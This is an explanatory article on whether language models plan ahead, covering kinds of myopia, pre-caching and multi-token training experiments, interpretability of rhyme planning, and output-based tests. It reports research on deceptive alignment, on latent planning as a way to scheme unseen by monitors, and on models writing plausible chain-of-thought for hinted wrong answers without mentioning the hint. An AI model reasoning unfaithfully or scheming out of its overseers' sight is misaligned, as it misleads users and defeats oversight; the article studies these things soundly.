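# Do Language Models Plan Ahead? Evidence Against the Picture of Myopic Next-Token Predictors

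## Background: next-token prediction, planning and three kinds of myopia

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text one token, or small piece, at a time. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether these models also prepare for text they have yet to write. They have trained models under altered rules, compared the texts that models produce, and read or changed the numbers inside a model as it writes. The results matter for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their makers intend, because some alignment researchers had hoped that training on one token at a time would lead to systems that take no account of the future.

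### How a language model reads and writes

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words, fragments of words and special characters such as the line break. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. The network gives each word a score: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

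The scores come from a transformer, the most widely used type of network. For each token position it keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) and revises that vector layer after layer. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two components that revise it. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP layers, which consist of artificial neurons, process information within one position. Attention in these models only runs backwards, so position 20 can draw on the hidden states at positions 1 to 19 but not on position 21, which during training holds the token to be predicted. The network computes its scores for the next token at each position from the last hidden state there.

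A hidden state can therefore affect both the prediction at its own position and, through attention, the computation at later positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, take it as known that transformers prepare information at one position and use it at later ones. They try to answer the harder question of why training produces this behavior.

Developers train the network on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, to predict each token from the ones before. The correct token is the one that comes next in the text, so no one has to label the data. The cross-entropy loss for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. If "all" is correct, a probability of 0.44 gives a loss of about 0.82, and a probability of 0.08 gives about 2.5. An algorithm averages these losses over a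 sequence and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average.

During this stage, which developers call pretraining, the network's predictions have no effect on the text that follows. Suppose it puts most of its probability on "the" after "So long and thanks for". It incurs the loss, then makes its next prediction from the true text, "So long and thanks for all". This practice is called teacher forcing.

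During generation, by contrast, a program picks one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the end. In the textbook's example, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77 after "all". An odd choice at one step becomes part of the context for every later step.

The usual ways of picking a token don't take later tokens into account. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, even when another would turn out better, and random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities. If a model prepares for later text, it has to do so while the network is computing those probabilities.

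Chatbots go through two more stages after pretraining. In instruction tuning, developers continue the training on examples of instructions with good responses. Then they train the model on people's preferences between pairs of responses, often through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that it receives more reward. A pure predictor is a model that has had only pretraining. Many of the models in the experiments, including Claude, have had further training, so they are not pure predictors.

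### The picture of a machine that only predicts the next word

This procedure makes it natural to see language models as a kind of autocomplete. Perrigo's 2025 TIME article, *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, reported a conventional wisdom, "in at least some quarters", that AI models are "merely sophisticated autocomplete machines". On this picture, a model writes much as a phone keyboard suggests words. It produces each word because that word fits the preceding ones, and the end of the sentence plays no part until the model gets there. People also conclude from this picture that such a system can't really think or understand, because all it does is guess the next word.

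Even researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, guessed that Claude wrote poetry word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that they had set out to show that it didn't plan.

The weak point in the myopic picture is the step from a model's training task to how the finished model works. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander challenges that step by comparing training to evolution. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about either. Training likewise shaped the network to predict well without determining what it computes to do so. Alexander gives an example from inside Claude, which predicts where a line of text will break by representing quantities such as the current character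 count as positions on coiled curves in a six-dimensional space, and comparing them by rotating the curves.

That is much more than a table of which word tends to follow which, but it is still a calculation about the next token, so it doesn't show that models prepare for later ones. Alexander's argument shows that a model trained to predict the next word doesn't necessarily pick each word as it comes. His argument is also consistent with a model that does, so only experiments on particular models can settle whether they plan ahead.

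### Three senses of myopia

Alignment researchers approached the same issue in terms of myopia, or disregard of the future. The word has referred to at least three properties, and an argument can easily shift from one to another.

Cognitive myopia means that the model computes nothing about the text beyond the next token. Such a model is like a driver who follows a navigation app turn by turn without knowing where the road leads.

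Prediction myopia, which some authors call value myopia, means that each step of computation serves only to make the next prediction more accurate. A model with this property is like a student in an exam who uses the time set aside for question three only on question three. She may reason at length about it, but if it turns out to be easy, she won't use the spare minutes to work out a formula she will need for question nine.

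A model is consequence-blind if the effects of an output on later events play no part in how the model chooses it. A weather forecaster who announces rain because rain is likely is consequence-blind, but one who announces it to keep people at home, so that her prediction of quiet roads comes true, is not.

A predictor can have some of these properties without the others. Someone guessing the next move in the printed record of a chess game does better by working out how the opponent would reply. Such a guesser isn't cognitively myopic, but may well be prediction-myopic, because all the thought goes into the present guess. The honest forecaster can study charts for next week, and on Monday she can draw up a table that she will need on Friday. She is then neither cognitively myopic nor prediction-myopic, but she is still consequence-blind as long as she never changes a forecast because of its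 effect on the public. So evidence that a model works on a later word while it writes an earlier one counts against cognitive myopia. Whether it counts against prediction myopia depends on whether the work serves the present prediction or later ones, and it may not count against consequence-blindness at all.

Researchers cared about myopia because they worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger (2021) noted that deception can be seen as giving up reward now for reward later, which suggests that a system indifferent to the future has no reason to deceive. They gave the example of a button that earns an agent one point in the current episode but loses it ten in the next. An agent that does not press the button resembles a deceiver, and they wanted an agent that reliably presses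 it. Such an agent gives no weight to later reward, and the closest equivalent for a text predictor is prediction myopia. They were wary of this hope and warned that short-sighted training need not produce a short-sighted system.

### Forward and backward planning

Planning ordinarily means working out which steps lead to a goal. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines it by conditions that an experiment can check. Suppose a model has received *n* tokens and holds an internal representation of some word or concept *t*. Forward planning occurs if that representation causes the model to produce *t* at a later position *n* + *k*, with *k* greater than 1. Backward planning occurs if the representation also causes the model to write words in between that lead up to *t* and make it fit.

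A couplet from Lindsey and colleagues illustrates the difference between improvisation and planning. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that improvises would write "His hunger was like a starving" without representing an ending in advance, and only then choose a word that makes sense and rhymes with "grab it". With forward planning, the model would represent "rabbit" before beginning the second line, and that representation would be part of the reason the line ends as it does. With backward planning, the representation would also account for "like a starving", a phrase that prepares for a hungry animal. The finished line would be the same in each case, but Lindsey and colleagues found evidence inside the model that favoured both forward and backward planning.

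A model can plan forward without planning backward. Hanna and Ameisen give the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well form a representation of Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and if removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the model planned forward. But "is" would come next whatever the capital's name, so writing it requires no backward planning. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", "an" is correct only because of the word after it. A model that writes "an" because it already represents "accountant" has therefore planned backward from its goal, if only by one word.

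All of this is latent planning, which a model does in its hidden states without writing anything down. Explicit planning appears in the text itself, for example in a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer. A person or a monitoring program can read an explicit plan but can't read a latent one from the output. Hanna and Ameisen mention the danger that a model could use latent planning to scheme without alerting the people monitoring it.

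### Information that is present and information that has an effect

Researchers have to look inside the network to find a latent plan, and they can easily misread what they find. A hidden state may contain information that lets them predict a later word, even if nothing in the network uses that information.

The usual tool for detecting information in hidden states is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one particular thing from them. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 others. Each probe received the hidden state at a chosen position, such as the line break after the first line, and was trained to predict the word that would end the second line. Success shows that the hidden state contains information about that word, but not that the model planned it, because attention may simply have copied the sound of the first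 line's last word into the line break. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that can only write 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later numbers, even though the model does no planning.

Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects what the model writes. Researchers run the model on two first lines with different rhymes. They replace the hidden state at one position and layer of the first run with the matching state from the second, then let the model continue. If the new line now tends to rhyme with the first line from the second run, the model was using what that state contained, and the position is a planning site. Ma and Rui found that probing and patching can disagree. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, but patching there did almost nothing because the models kept taking the rhyme from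 the last word of the first line.

Steering is a blunter intervention, in which researchers add a vector to a hidden state or change the strength of a feature, a unit in an auxiliary network that tends to respond to a single recognisable concept. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the "rabbit" concept from Claude's internal state, the line ended in "habit" instead. This shows that the model had been relying on a concept it had formed itself, since removing that concept changed the ending. When they added "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Because the researchers supplied that word, the second experiment shows only that the model can write towards a target once it has one.

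## What next-token training rewards, in theory and in training experiments

Next-token training can push a network to deal with text beyond the next token for two reasons. A good guess about a later word can make the current prediction more accurate. Computation at the current position can also make later predictions more accurate, because later positions can use its hidden states. Only computation done for the sake of later predictions is incompatible with prediction myopia.

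### Looking ahead to predict the present word

In an invented example, the text after "Someone who handles financial records is" continues with "an accountant" 60% of the time and with "a" and a noun such as "bookkeeper" the other 40%. A model that works out the likely nouns first can give "an" a probability of 0.6 and "a" a probability of 0.4. Its loss is then −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 when the text has "an" and −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92 when it has "a". The expected loss is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.92 ≈ 0.67 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms).

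A model that ignores the noun would predict each article according to its overall frequency. If 15% of articles are "an", its loss is 1.90 nats when the text has "an" and 0.16 when it has "a". Its expected loss is 0.6 × 1.90 + 0.4 × 0.16, or about 1.20 nats. This model has a lower loss than the other one when "a" is correct, but its average loss is about 0.53 nats higher, so training pushes it towards taking the noun into account.

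That reduction in loss comes entirely from predicting the article. The calculation doesn't include the loss on "accountant", so the incentive would remain even if the computation at each step served only the prediction made at that step. Training also rewards the right probability however the network reaches it. A network could learn directly that "an" is common after talk of financial records, without ever representing "accountant", and only experiments on a model's hidden states can show whether it takes that shortcut.

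### Preparing for predictions still to come

The incentive to prepare for later predictions shows up in the arithmetic of training. Call the loss at position *j* ℓⱼ, so that the total loss over a text of *n* positions is L = ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ. Training changes the weights according to the gradient of L, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss. The network uses the same weights at every position, so a single weight affects L in many places at once. To separate these effects, imagine that each position *i* has its own copy of the weights, and write ∇ᵢℓⱼ for the gradient of the loss at *j* with respect to the copy at *i*. Attention only runs backwards, so the copy at *i* can't affect any loss before *i*. Adding up the remaining terms gives

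∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇ᵢℓⱼ, over all pairs with i ≤ j.

With three positions, the gradient has six terms. The terms ∇₁ℓ₁, ∇₂ℓ₂ and ∇₃ℓ₃ adjust the computation at each position to improve the prediction made there. The terms ∇₁ℓ₂, ∇₁ℓ₃ and ∇₂ℓ₃ adjust the computation at an earlier position to improve a later prediction. These cross terms can lead the network to store something at position 1 that is useless for the prediction made there.

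A text of 64 tokens has 64 same-position terms and 2,016 cross terms, but the cross terms don't dominate training just because there are more of them. Wu and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient at saved checkpoints of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million weights, and the same-position part was larger throughout training.

The cross terms work only through hidden states. Teacher forcing supplies the true next token whatever the model predicts, so a model can't make its later predictions easier by raising the probability of a token that is easy to continue from. Doing so would only worsen its current prediction. This is the basis for the claim that predictive training is consequence-blind.

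Preparing for later tokens can worsen the present prediction only if the network's capacity is limited. A hidden state has a fixed length and the network has a fixed number of layers, so a network that does one thing at a position may have to leave out another. Suppose that some part of the network could either reduce the loss on the present token by 0.01 nats or record a fact that reduces the loss at later positions by 0.05 nats in total. Training on the total loss favours recording the fact. The network then predicts the present token slightly less well than it could have, because it uses less of its capacity for that prediction.

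### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and the myopia gap

Training experiments can address whether language models do this to any great extent. Wu and colleagues, who ran the best-known ones in 2024, distinguished two explanations for why earlier hidden states contain information that is useful at later positions. On the pre-caching hypothesis, the network computes features that are irrelevant to the current prediction because they will help with later ones. On the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that are most useful for the current prediction also happen to be the ones needed for later predictions.

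After the words "The Eiffel Tower", the next word is very likely "is" or "was", and knowing the city's name helps little in predicting it. A network that retrieves "Paris" at this point because a later position may need it is pre-caching. But the network also has to recognise that the words name a building, since that makes "is" more likely than "said". If a later position uses the same information to predict "tall", the network is following breadcrumbs.

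To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues defined a myopic model. Roughly, a model is myopic if changing the weights used for present predictions, with earlier computations held fixed, would not improve those predictions. Formally, weights θ̃ are myopic if θ = θ̃ minimises the sum over all positions of ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ), where the last entry is the weights used at position *i* and the others are the weights used before it. Minimising the sum of ℓᵢ(θ, …, θ) instead would reward preparation, because it would also adjust the weights used at earlier positions to help position *i*.

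The myopia gap is the lowest total loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest total loss any model of the same design can reach. It can't be negative. If it is close to zero, a network can do almost as well without preparing for the future, which is what the breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts. The gap depends on the data as well as the network, so the same design may need pre-caching for one kind of text but not another.

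To train a myopic model, Wu and colleagues removed the cross terms from the gradient. Later positions could still read earlier hidden states through attention, but the training program treated those states as fixed numbers. A later position's loss could therefore change how that position read the states, but not how the network computed them. Wu and colleagues proved that this procedure leads to a myopic model under certain conditions, one of which is that the loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Real networks don't meet this condition, so the proof supports the method but doesn't guarantee its results.

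### A task that requires pre-caching

Their first test used a task they designed so that preparing in advance would help. At each position, the network receives a random number *x* and a coin flip that comes up heads with probability *p*. On tails, it only has to return *x*. On heads, it must return the sum of sin(10*x*) over the ten previous values of *x*.

A two-layer network can solve this task by computing the sines in advance. At every position, the first layer computes sin(10*x*) for the current number and stores it, though the current answer never needs it. When heads comes up, the second layer adds up the ten stored values. A network that doesn't prepare has to gather ten raw numbers and compute ten sines in a single layer, which is much harder with the same number of weights.

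The normally trained networks had losses between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on *p*, while the myopic ones had losses between 0.97 and 1.26. A model that always answered zero would score 1.26, so the myopic networks learned little or nothing of the task. The normally trained networks prepared ahead even when *p* was 0.01, where a stored sine has about a 90% chance of never being used.

In the normally trained networks, a linear probe could read the sine of the current number from the hidden state after the first layer, but not the sines of earlier numbers. After the second layer, it could read those too. The probe couldn't have computed the sines itself, because sin(10*x*) has almost no linear relation to *x*.

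### How much pre-caching ordinary text calls for

The sine task shows that next-token training can produce pre-caching, but it gives little evidence of how much occurs in language. Wu and colleagues next trained networks with the design of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million weights. They trained them from random weights on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. They trained a normal model, a myopic model, and two others for comparison. The table gives their losses on unseen text.

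| Model | What it learns from earlier positions | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Reads their hidden states, and shapes them for later use | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Reads their hidden states, but can't shape them for later use | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | Reads the hidden states of the finished normal model | 3.26 |
| No access to the past | Reads nothing from earlier positions | 5.33 |

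The estimated myopia gap is therefore 0.12 nats, which means the myopic model typically gave the correct token about 11% less probability than the normal one did. This is small compared with the roughly 2.05 nats that the normal model gained over the model that couldn't read the past. The myopic model got about 94% of that benefit from hidden states that training had not adapted for later use, so most of what GPT-2 needs from earlier positions seems to be breadcrumbs.

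The experiment with the locally myopic model tested how much accuracy on the present token the normal model loses by preparing for later ones. The myopic model read the finished normal model's hidden states, which already included any preparation, so it could use all of its own capacity for the present prediction. It improved on the normal model by only 0.02 nats, so the normal model can't have been giving up much present accuracy.

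The gap also varied with position. On a long text made up of books, the myopic model did better than the normal one on the first few tokens of a sequence, where there was little earlier text to draw on, and then fell behind. This is what one would expect if the normal model uses some of its computation on early tokens to help predict later ones.

The results for arithmetic were very different. Wu and colleagues trained the same network design on multiplication, with the digits in reverse order and all numbers padded with zeros to the same length. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the normally trained network got 99% of the answers right and the myopic network got 26%. Longer padding helped the normal network but hurt the myopic one, whose accuracy on two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5% when the padding grew from five digits to ten. A padding zero is trivial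 to predict, so a normal network can use that position to work on the product, while myopic training rewards only predicting another zero there.

### Does the gap grow with the size of the model?

Wu and colleagues then compared Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. From the 70-million-weight model upwards, the gap between normal and myopic training increased with size. They concluded that pre-caching matters little in small language models but matters more in larger ones.

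The Pythia evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 evidence in one respect. Training the larger models from scratch would have taken more data than the experiment used, so it started from the published models and continued training them for 10 million sequences, either normally or myopically. The published models had all been trained normally and had presumably already learned to pre-cache. The experiment therefore measures the effect of removing the incentive to pre-cache partway through training, which may differ from the effect of training without it from the start.

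Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, got a result similar to that of the Pythia experiment in informal runs. They trained four normal and four myopic transformers with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights on the same data, and tuned the training settings separately for each design. The myopic model performed only minimally worse than the normal one at 117 million weights, but the gap grew with size. The researchers published no numbers and warned readers not to take the runs as strong evidence.

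These models are all small by 2026 standards. If the trend continued, the gap would be substantial in the largest models, but neither group measured it in models with more than 2.8 billion weights.

### What a small gap leaves open

A small myopia gap shows that a network could do nearly as well without preparing for later tokens, but a given network may still be preparing. Wu and colleagues point out that the gap is the improvement in later predictions from preparing minus the resulting loss on present ones. If preparing worsens present predictions by 0.30 nats per token and improves later ones by 0.35, the gap is only 0.05, even though the network uses a large share of its capacity to prepare. The GPT-2 experiment checked for this with a locally myopic model, whose advantage of 0.02 nats suggests that both quantities were small there.

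The gap is also an average over all tokens. If one token in a thousand depended on preparation, and a myopic model's loss were 3 nats higher on each of them, its average loss would rise by only 0.003 nats. Those few tokens could still be the important ones, such as the answer to a sum or the turning point of an argument. The multiplication results show how much a model's performance can depend on pre-caching in one kind of text, even if it does without pre-caching in most others. The sequences in these experiments were only 64 tokens long, so they left little room for long-range preparation.

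The myopia gap does not measure the incentive that the "a" and "an" example illustrates. A myopically trained model can still work out a likely noun to predict the article, because doing so improves its prediction at that same position. Even if the gap were zero, a model could do a great deal of this kind of look-ahead.

### A third source of useful features

In a follow-up, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) studied where features that don't help predict the next token come from. Besides pre-caching and breadcrumbs, they identified a third source, which they call circuit sharing. Because the network uses the same weights at every position, a feature that is useful at one position tends to appear at others, even where it serves no purpose. So information about later text in a hidden state may be there only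 because the same computation is useful at another position.

They also found a simple task that myopic training can't teach. Each sequence starts with ten tokens picked at random from a set that includes "A". The next ten are drawn from whichever tokens most often followed "A" in the first ten. A two-layer network can solve this if its first layer marks every token that comes right after an "A" and its second layer counts the marked tokens. But the marks don't help predict the first ten tokens, which are random, so myopic training didn't reward making them, and the myopic networks never learned the task.

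On ordinary language, Rofin and colleagues measured a much larger gap in loss between myopic and normal networks than the 2024 experiments had. They trained tiny four-layer networks on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The myopic networks reached a loss of 3.29 and the normal ones 2.53. This gap of 0.76 nats is more than six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, a far larger network. The two experiments differ in data, design and length of training (only 1,000 steps for the tiny networks), so the results don't contradict the finding that the gap grows with size within one model family, but they do show that a small model doesn't always have a small gap.

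Probes could still read simple grammar, such as parts of speech, about equally well from the myopic and the normal networks. The normal networks used pre-caching to represent a less local feature, the token's position in the original story, which could differ from its position in the input because the networks saw only an excerpt of each story.

Rofin and colleagues then studied Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion weights, which was too large for them to retrain. They took some 14,500 interpretable features from its hidden states, switched each one off, and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on the following ones. Features with unusually delayed or immediate effects often related to code or the formal structure of text. They also trained a linear map to guess, from a hidden state, tokens up to five places further on. The map relied less on features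 with delayed effects, although it should have relied on them most if pre-caching explained why such guesses work.

They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence that, typically, when a future token can be read from a hidden state, the information is there mostly because it helps with the current prediction. But an average over miscellaneous text would hardly change if a model planned ahead only in certain passages, such as the end of a line of verse.

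### Do the two jobs get in each other's way?

If present and later predictions compete for capacity, a network that handles them separately should do better. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* by inserting an extra position after every token. The original position stores information for later predictions, and the extra one makes the current prediction. Only nearby later positions can read the extra one. The models had between 53 million and 1.68 billion weights, and each had as many weights as the standard transformer it was compared with.

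The separated design had a lower loss at every size, and its advantage grew from 0.042 nats in the smallest model to 0.068 in the largest. But the separated design also does more computation per token. To control for this, Monea and colleagues trained another variant that had the extra position but used it for both jobs. That variant got much of the benefit, about 70% in the largest model. The remaining advantage of separation was close to 0.02 nats at all five sizes, so the growth in the total advantage isn't evidence that competition gets worse with scale.

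The two jobs interfere with each other, but on this evidence the interference is mild and doesn't grow with network size. On text from other sources the remaining advantage was larger, between 0.05 and 0.1 nats, again without a steady trend. These results are compatible with a myopia gap that grows with size, because the gap measures how much a network gains from being able to prepare, and a larger network may gain more from preparation without giving up more for it.

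### A task on which next-token training fails to teach look-ahead

Even when training rewards looking ahead, the resulting network may not do it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, showed this with a very simple planning task. They were responding in part to the common criticism that a language model's small errors add up as it writes. With an error rate of 1% per token, a text of 200 tokens has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. They objected that this criticism assumes the model has learned to predict each token well and goes wrong only in using those predictions, so they looked for a case where training itself fails.

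In their task, several separate paths lead away from a central starting point. The network receives the starting point, a goal at the end of one of the paths, and a shuffled list of the connections between points. It has to write out the path to the goal, one point at a time. An easy way to do this is to work backwards from the goal, finding the point that leads to each one until reaching the start, and then write the path in forward order.

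Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 of these puzzles until the networks fit the training examples perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape, they did no better than chance, choosing the right path about half the time when there were two paths and about a fifth of the time when there were five. GPT-2 Large, which had already been pretrained on ordinary text, failed in the same way.

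The failure comes from teacher forcing, in which the network is given the true preceding text at each step of training. Once it has the first point on the correct path, it can look up each later point without reference to the goal, because only one connection leads onward. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. To confirm that the networks were using it, they supplied a first point from a random path. The networks nearly always followed that path, whether or not it led to the goal.

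Only the first point after the start requires look-ahead. In principle, the incentive to get it right is strong. With five paths, a random guess gives a loss of ln 5, or about 1.61 nats, three times the reduction in loss in the "a" and "an" example. But the network has to learn a whole chain of steps back from the goal, and until every step is right, its guess is no better than chance. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five steps, it would have to find the one correct combination out of 100,000 with no partial reduction in loss to guide it. Choosing an article is easier to learn because it depends on one likely noun, which a network can learn to use gradually.

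Bachmann and Nagarajan found support for this explanation when they had the networks write the path backwards, from the goal to the start. Every step then became a simple look-up, and even networks trained from scratch learned the task. This suggests that the networks could do the necessary steps but didn't learn to carry them out internally before writing the first point.

The other change was a form of multi-token training, in which the network has to predict the whole path without seeing any of it. It gets an uninformative placeholder in place of the true points, so it can't use the cheat. This usually made the task too hard, and the networks failed to fit even the training examples. But on some of the easier puzzles, they also learned to solve ones they hadn't been trained on. They learned the later points of the path before the earlier ones, which suggests that they had learned to work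 back from the goal.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same problem affects ordinary writing. In a novel that presents a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution, the author has to settle the backstory before writing the conflict. A model that is always given the true conflict and backstory in training could learn to write plausible resolutions without learning how to set them up. They acknowledge that this would be hard to test, and their experiments don't show it. Unlike the puzzle, ordinary text contains many dependencies of all lengths, including short ones that a network can learn first.

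### Training on several tokens at once

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) confirmed the failure and looked more closely at the remedy in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. They trained networks to predict the next several tokens from each position, though after training the networks still wrote one token at a time. On puzzles with two paths of five points, networks with ordinary next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they had. Networks trained to predict one additional token reached 100% with 500,000 examples.

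The Clever Hans cheat was only part of the explanation. Huang and colleagues made a version of the puzzle in which the path branches at every point, so seeing the previous point never determines the next one. On this version, ordinary training improved with more data and larger networks, so it can teach look-ahead when there is no shortcut. But multi-token training still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small network.

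They attribute the advantage to how the learning signal reaches the layers. In a two-layer network with ordinary training, each layer becomes useful only once the other has learned its part. Adding an output for the token after next gives the first layer its own signal. That layer learns to attend to the goal, and the second layer then learns to find the point that leads there. They proved this for a simplified network and saw the same attention pattern in a larger, standard one.

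Multi-token training also helped on less artificial problems, though by very different amounts. In Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 60% with ordinary training to 65% when the network predicted seven tokens at a time. On logic puzzles that require finding values that satisfy every condition, accuracy rose from 10% to 87%.

Training networks to predict several tokens at once doesn't always work. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), ordinary training again failed on the path puzzle. On the hardest version, with five paths of length five, networks trained to predict four tokens at a time failed too. Only a network trained to predict the order of the upcoming tokens solved it perfectly. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025)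 addresses a related weakness, that standard transformers plan reliably mainly along paths that occurred in their training data. It combines multi-token training with changes to the network's design meant to help it join known connections into new paths.

Developers of large models already use multi-token training. Huang and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 as an example. This training requires a hidden state to support predictions of several coming tokens, so it directly rewards the network for representing text beyond the next token, whether or not that helps predict the next one.

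## Tests that look only at what models write

The training experiments show what next-token training can reward, but not what a trained model does. The easiest way to find out is to give the model a prompt and study its response. This works even for commercial models whose hidden states outsiders can't see. Some developers also provide next-token probabilities, which contain more information than the text alone.

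The choice between "a" and "an" is a simple test of whether a model anticipates the next word. In an online discussion in late 2022, one commenter gave GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, a description of a fierce orange predator from India, ending with "The animal in the cage is". GPT-3 preferred "a", as it should if it expected "tiger". After a description of a clever orange ape from Indonesia, it split its probability about 55 to 45 between "a" and "an", and it wrote "orangutan" after either. The commenter estimated the usual ratio in English at roughly 95 to 5, so GPT-3 gave "an" a much higher probability than usual.

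GPT-3 seems to have taken the upcoming noun into account, which is some evidence against cognitive myopia but not against prediction myopia. The evidence is weak because the two descriptions differ in many words and, as the commenter acknowledged, GPT-3 might have linked the article directly to those words.

### Steering away from offensive text

The discussion was about an experiment by two alignment researchers looking for evidence against prediction myopia. They expected to find this evidence in models trained further on whole responses, because such training can reward a model for choosing a slightly worse token now if it leads to a better response overall.

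Each prompt asked the model to choose between two options with equal probability. Option A might contain insults and false claims, and option B a friendly greeting. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for "A" and "B" as the next token. The letters are neutral, so a model that strongly preferred "B" must have been responding to the text attached to them. The researchers ran more than 1,000 prompts, built from about 25 templates and 32 pairs of options in different orders. They tested GPT-3 and four versions of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 to follow instructions.

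Three of the four InstructGPT models were noticeably less likely than GPT-3 to choose the offensive option. On control prompts, the InstructGPT models gave the two letters almost equal probability on average. The researchers first thought the models were anticipating the offensive text they would have to write after choosing "A". They then noticed that this text was already in the prompt, right beside the letter, so a model could simply have learned to avoid any token that appears near offensive text.

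One commenter objected that good next-token prediction alone would produce steering. Suppose a prompt introduces a dialogue in which the AI never says anything offensive. A model that predicts well will give the offensive option, "A", a low probability, because a dialogue in which the AI picks it is less likely to fit that description. The model would look as if it were planning to avoid offence, but each probability would only be its best prediction of the next token.

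Another commenter made a related point mathematically. The probability of a passage is the product of its next-token probabilities:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂).

The loss on a whole passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens, and the true probabilities minimise both the total and the loss on each token. An ideal predictor would gain nothing by giving a less accurate probability now for the sake of later tokens. Real networks may still give up some accuracy on the current token to prepare for later ones, but that gives them no reason to steer the text.

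The researchers agreed that steering under an explicit instruction to be inoffensive is consistent with myopia. They argued that the informative cases are those without such an instruction, in models trained on whole responses. They planned to compare prompts that require only a letter with prompts that tell the model to "say" the chosen option in full. If a model avoided "A" more when it would have to write out the offensive text, that text would seem to be influencing the choice. This is a better test, but the commenter's objection still partly applies, because a model that had learned to predict inoffensive responses would also give "A" a low probability when offensive text had to follow.

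They also suggested a test for pure predictors. If one in 10,000 uses of "this" in the training text comes before a strange symbol and a long run of the letter "a", an accurate predictor gives the symbol a probability of 0.0001 after "this". A model that steered towards text it could easily predict would give the symbol a higher probability, because every token after it would be easy to predict. That excess would be evidence against consequence-blindness. Teacher forcing gives a model no incentive to steer this way, and the researchers would have been surprised to find it in GPT-3.

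### Reasoning that arrives at a hinted answer

Longer responses give a model more room to choose a conclusion and write towards it. Researchers have tested this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint towards a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they read its chain of thought to see how it got there. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this test by Turpin and colleagues (2023). When the answer to every example question in the prompt was "(A)", models wrote reasoning in favour of "(A)" on the new question as well.

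Chua and colleagues tested nine kinds of biasing hints on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that predates reasoning models. They measured how much more often it gave a particular wrong answer with the hint than without it. A user's suggestion raised the rate by 23 percentage points. A black square, which marked the right answers in the examples and a wrong one in the final question, raised it by 52 points. In responses that the researchers checked by hand, GPT-3.5 mentioned the hint 4% of the time when it was a user's suggestion or an argument for the wrong answer, and never mentioned the other kinds.

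In one example, GPT-3.5 wrote without a hint that oil spills typically reduce the availability of nutrients. When given a hint towards the opposite answer, it wrote that oil can break down and so increase the nutrients available to plants. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions in academic subjects, 27.2% of its responses contained this kind of logically valid reasoning for the wrong answer.

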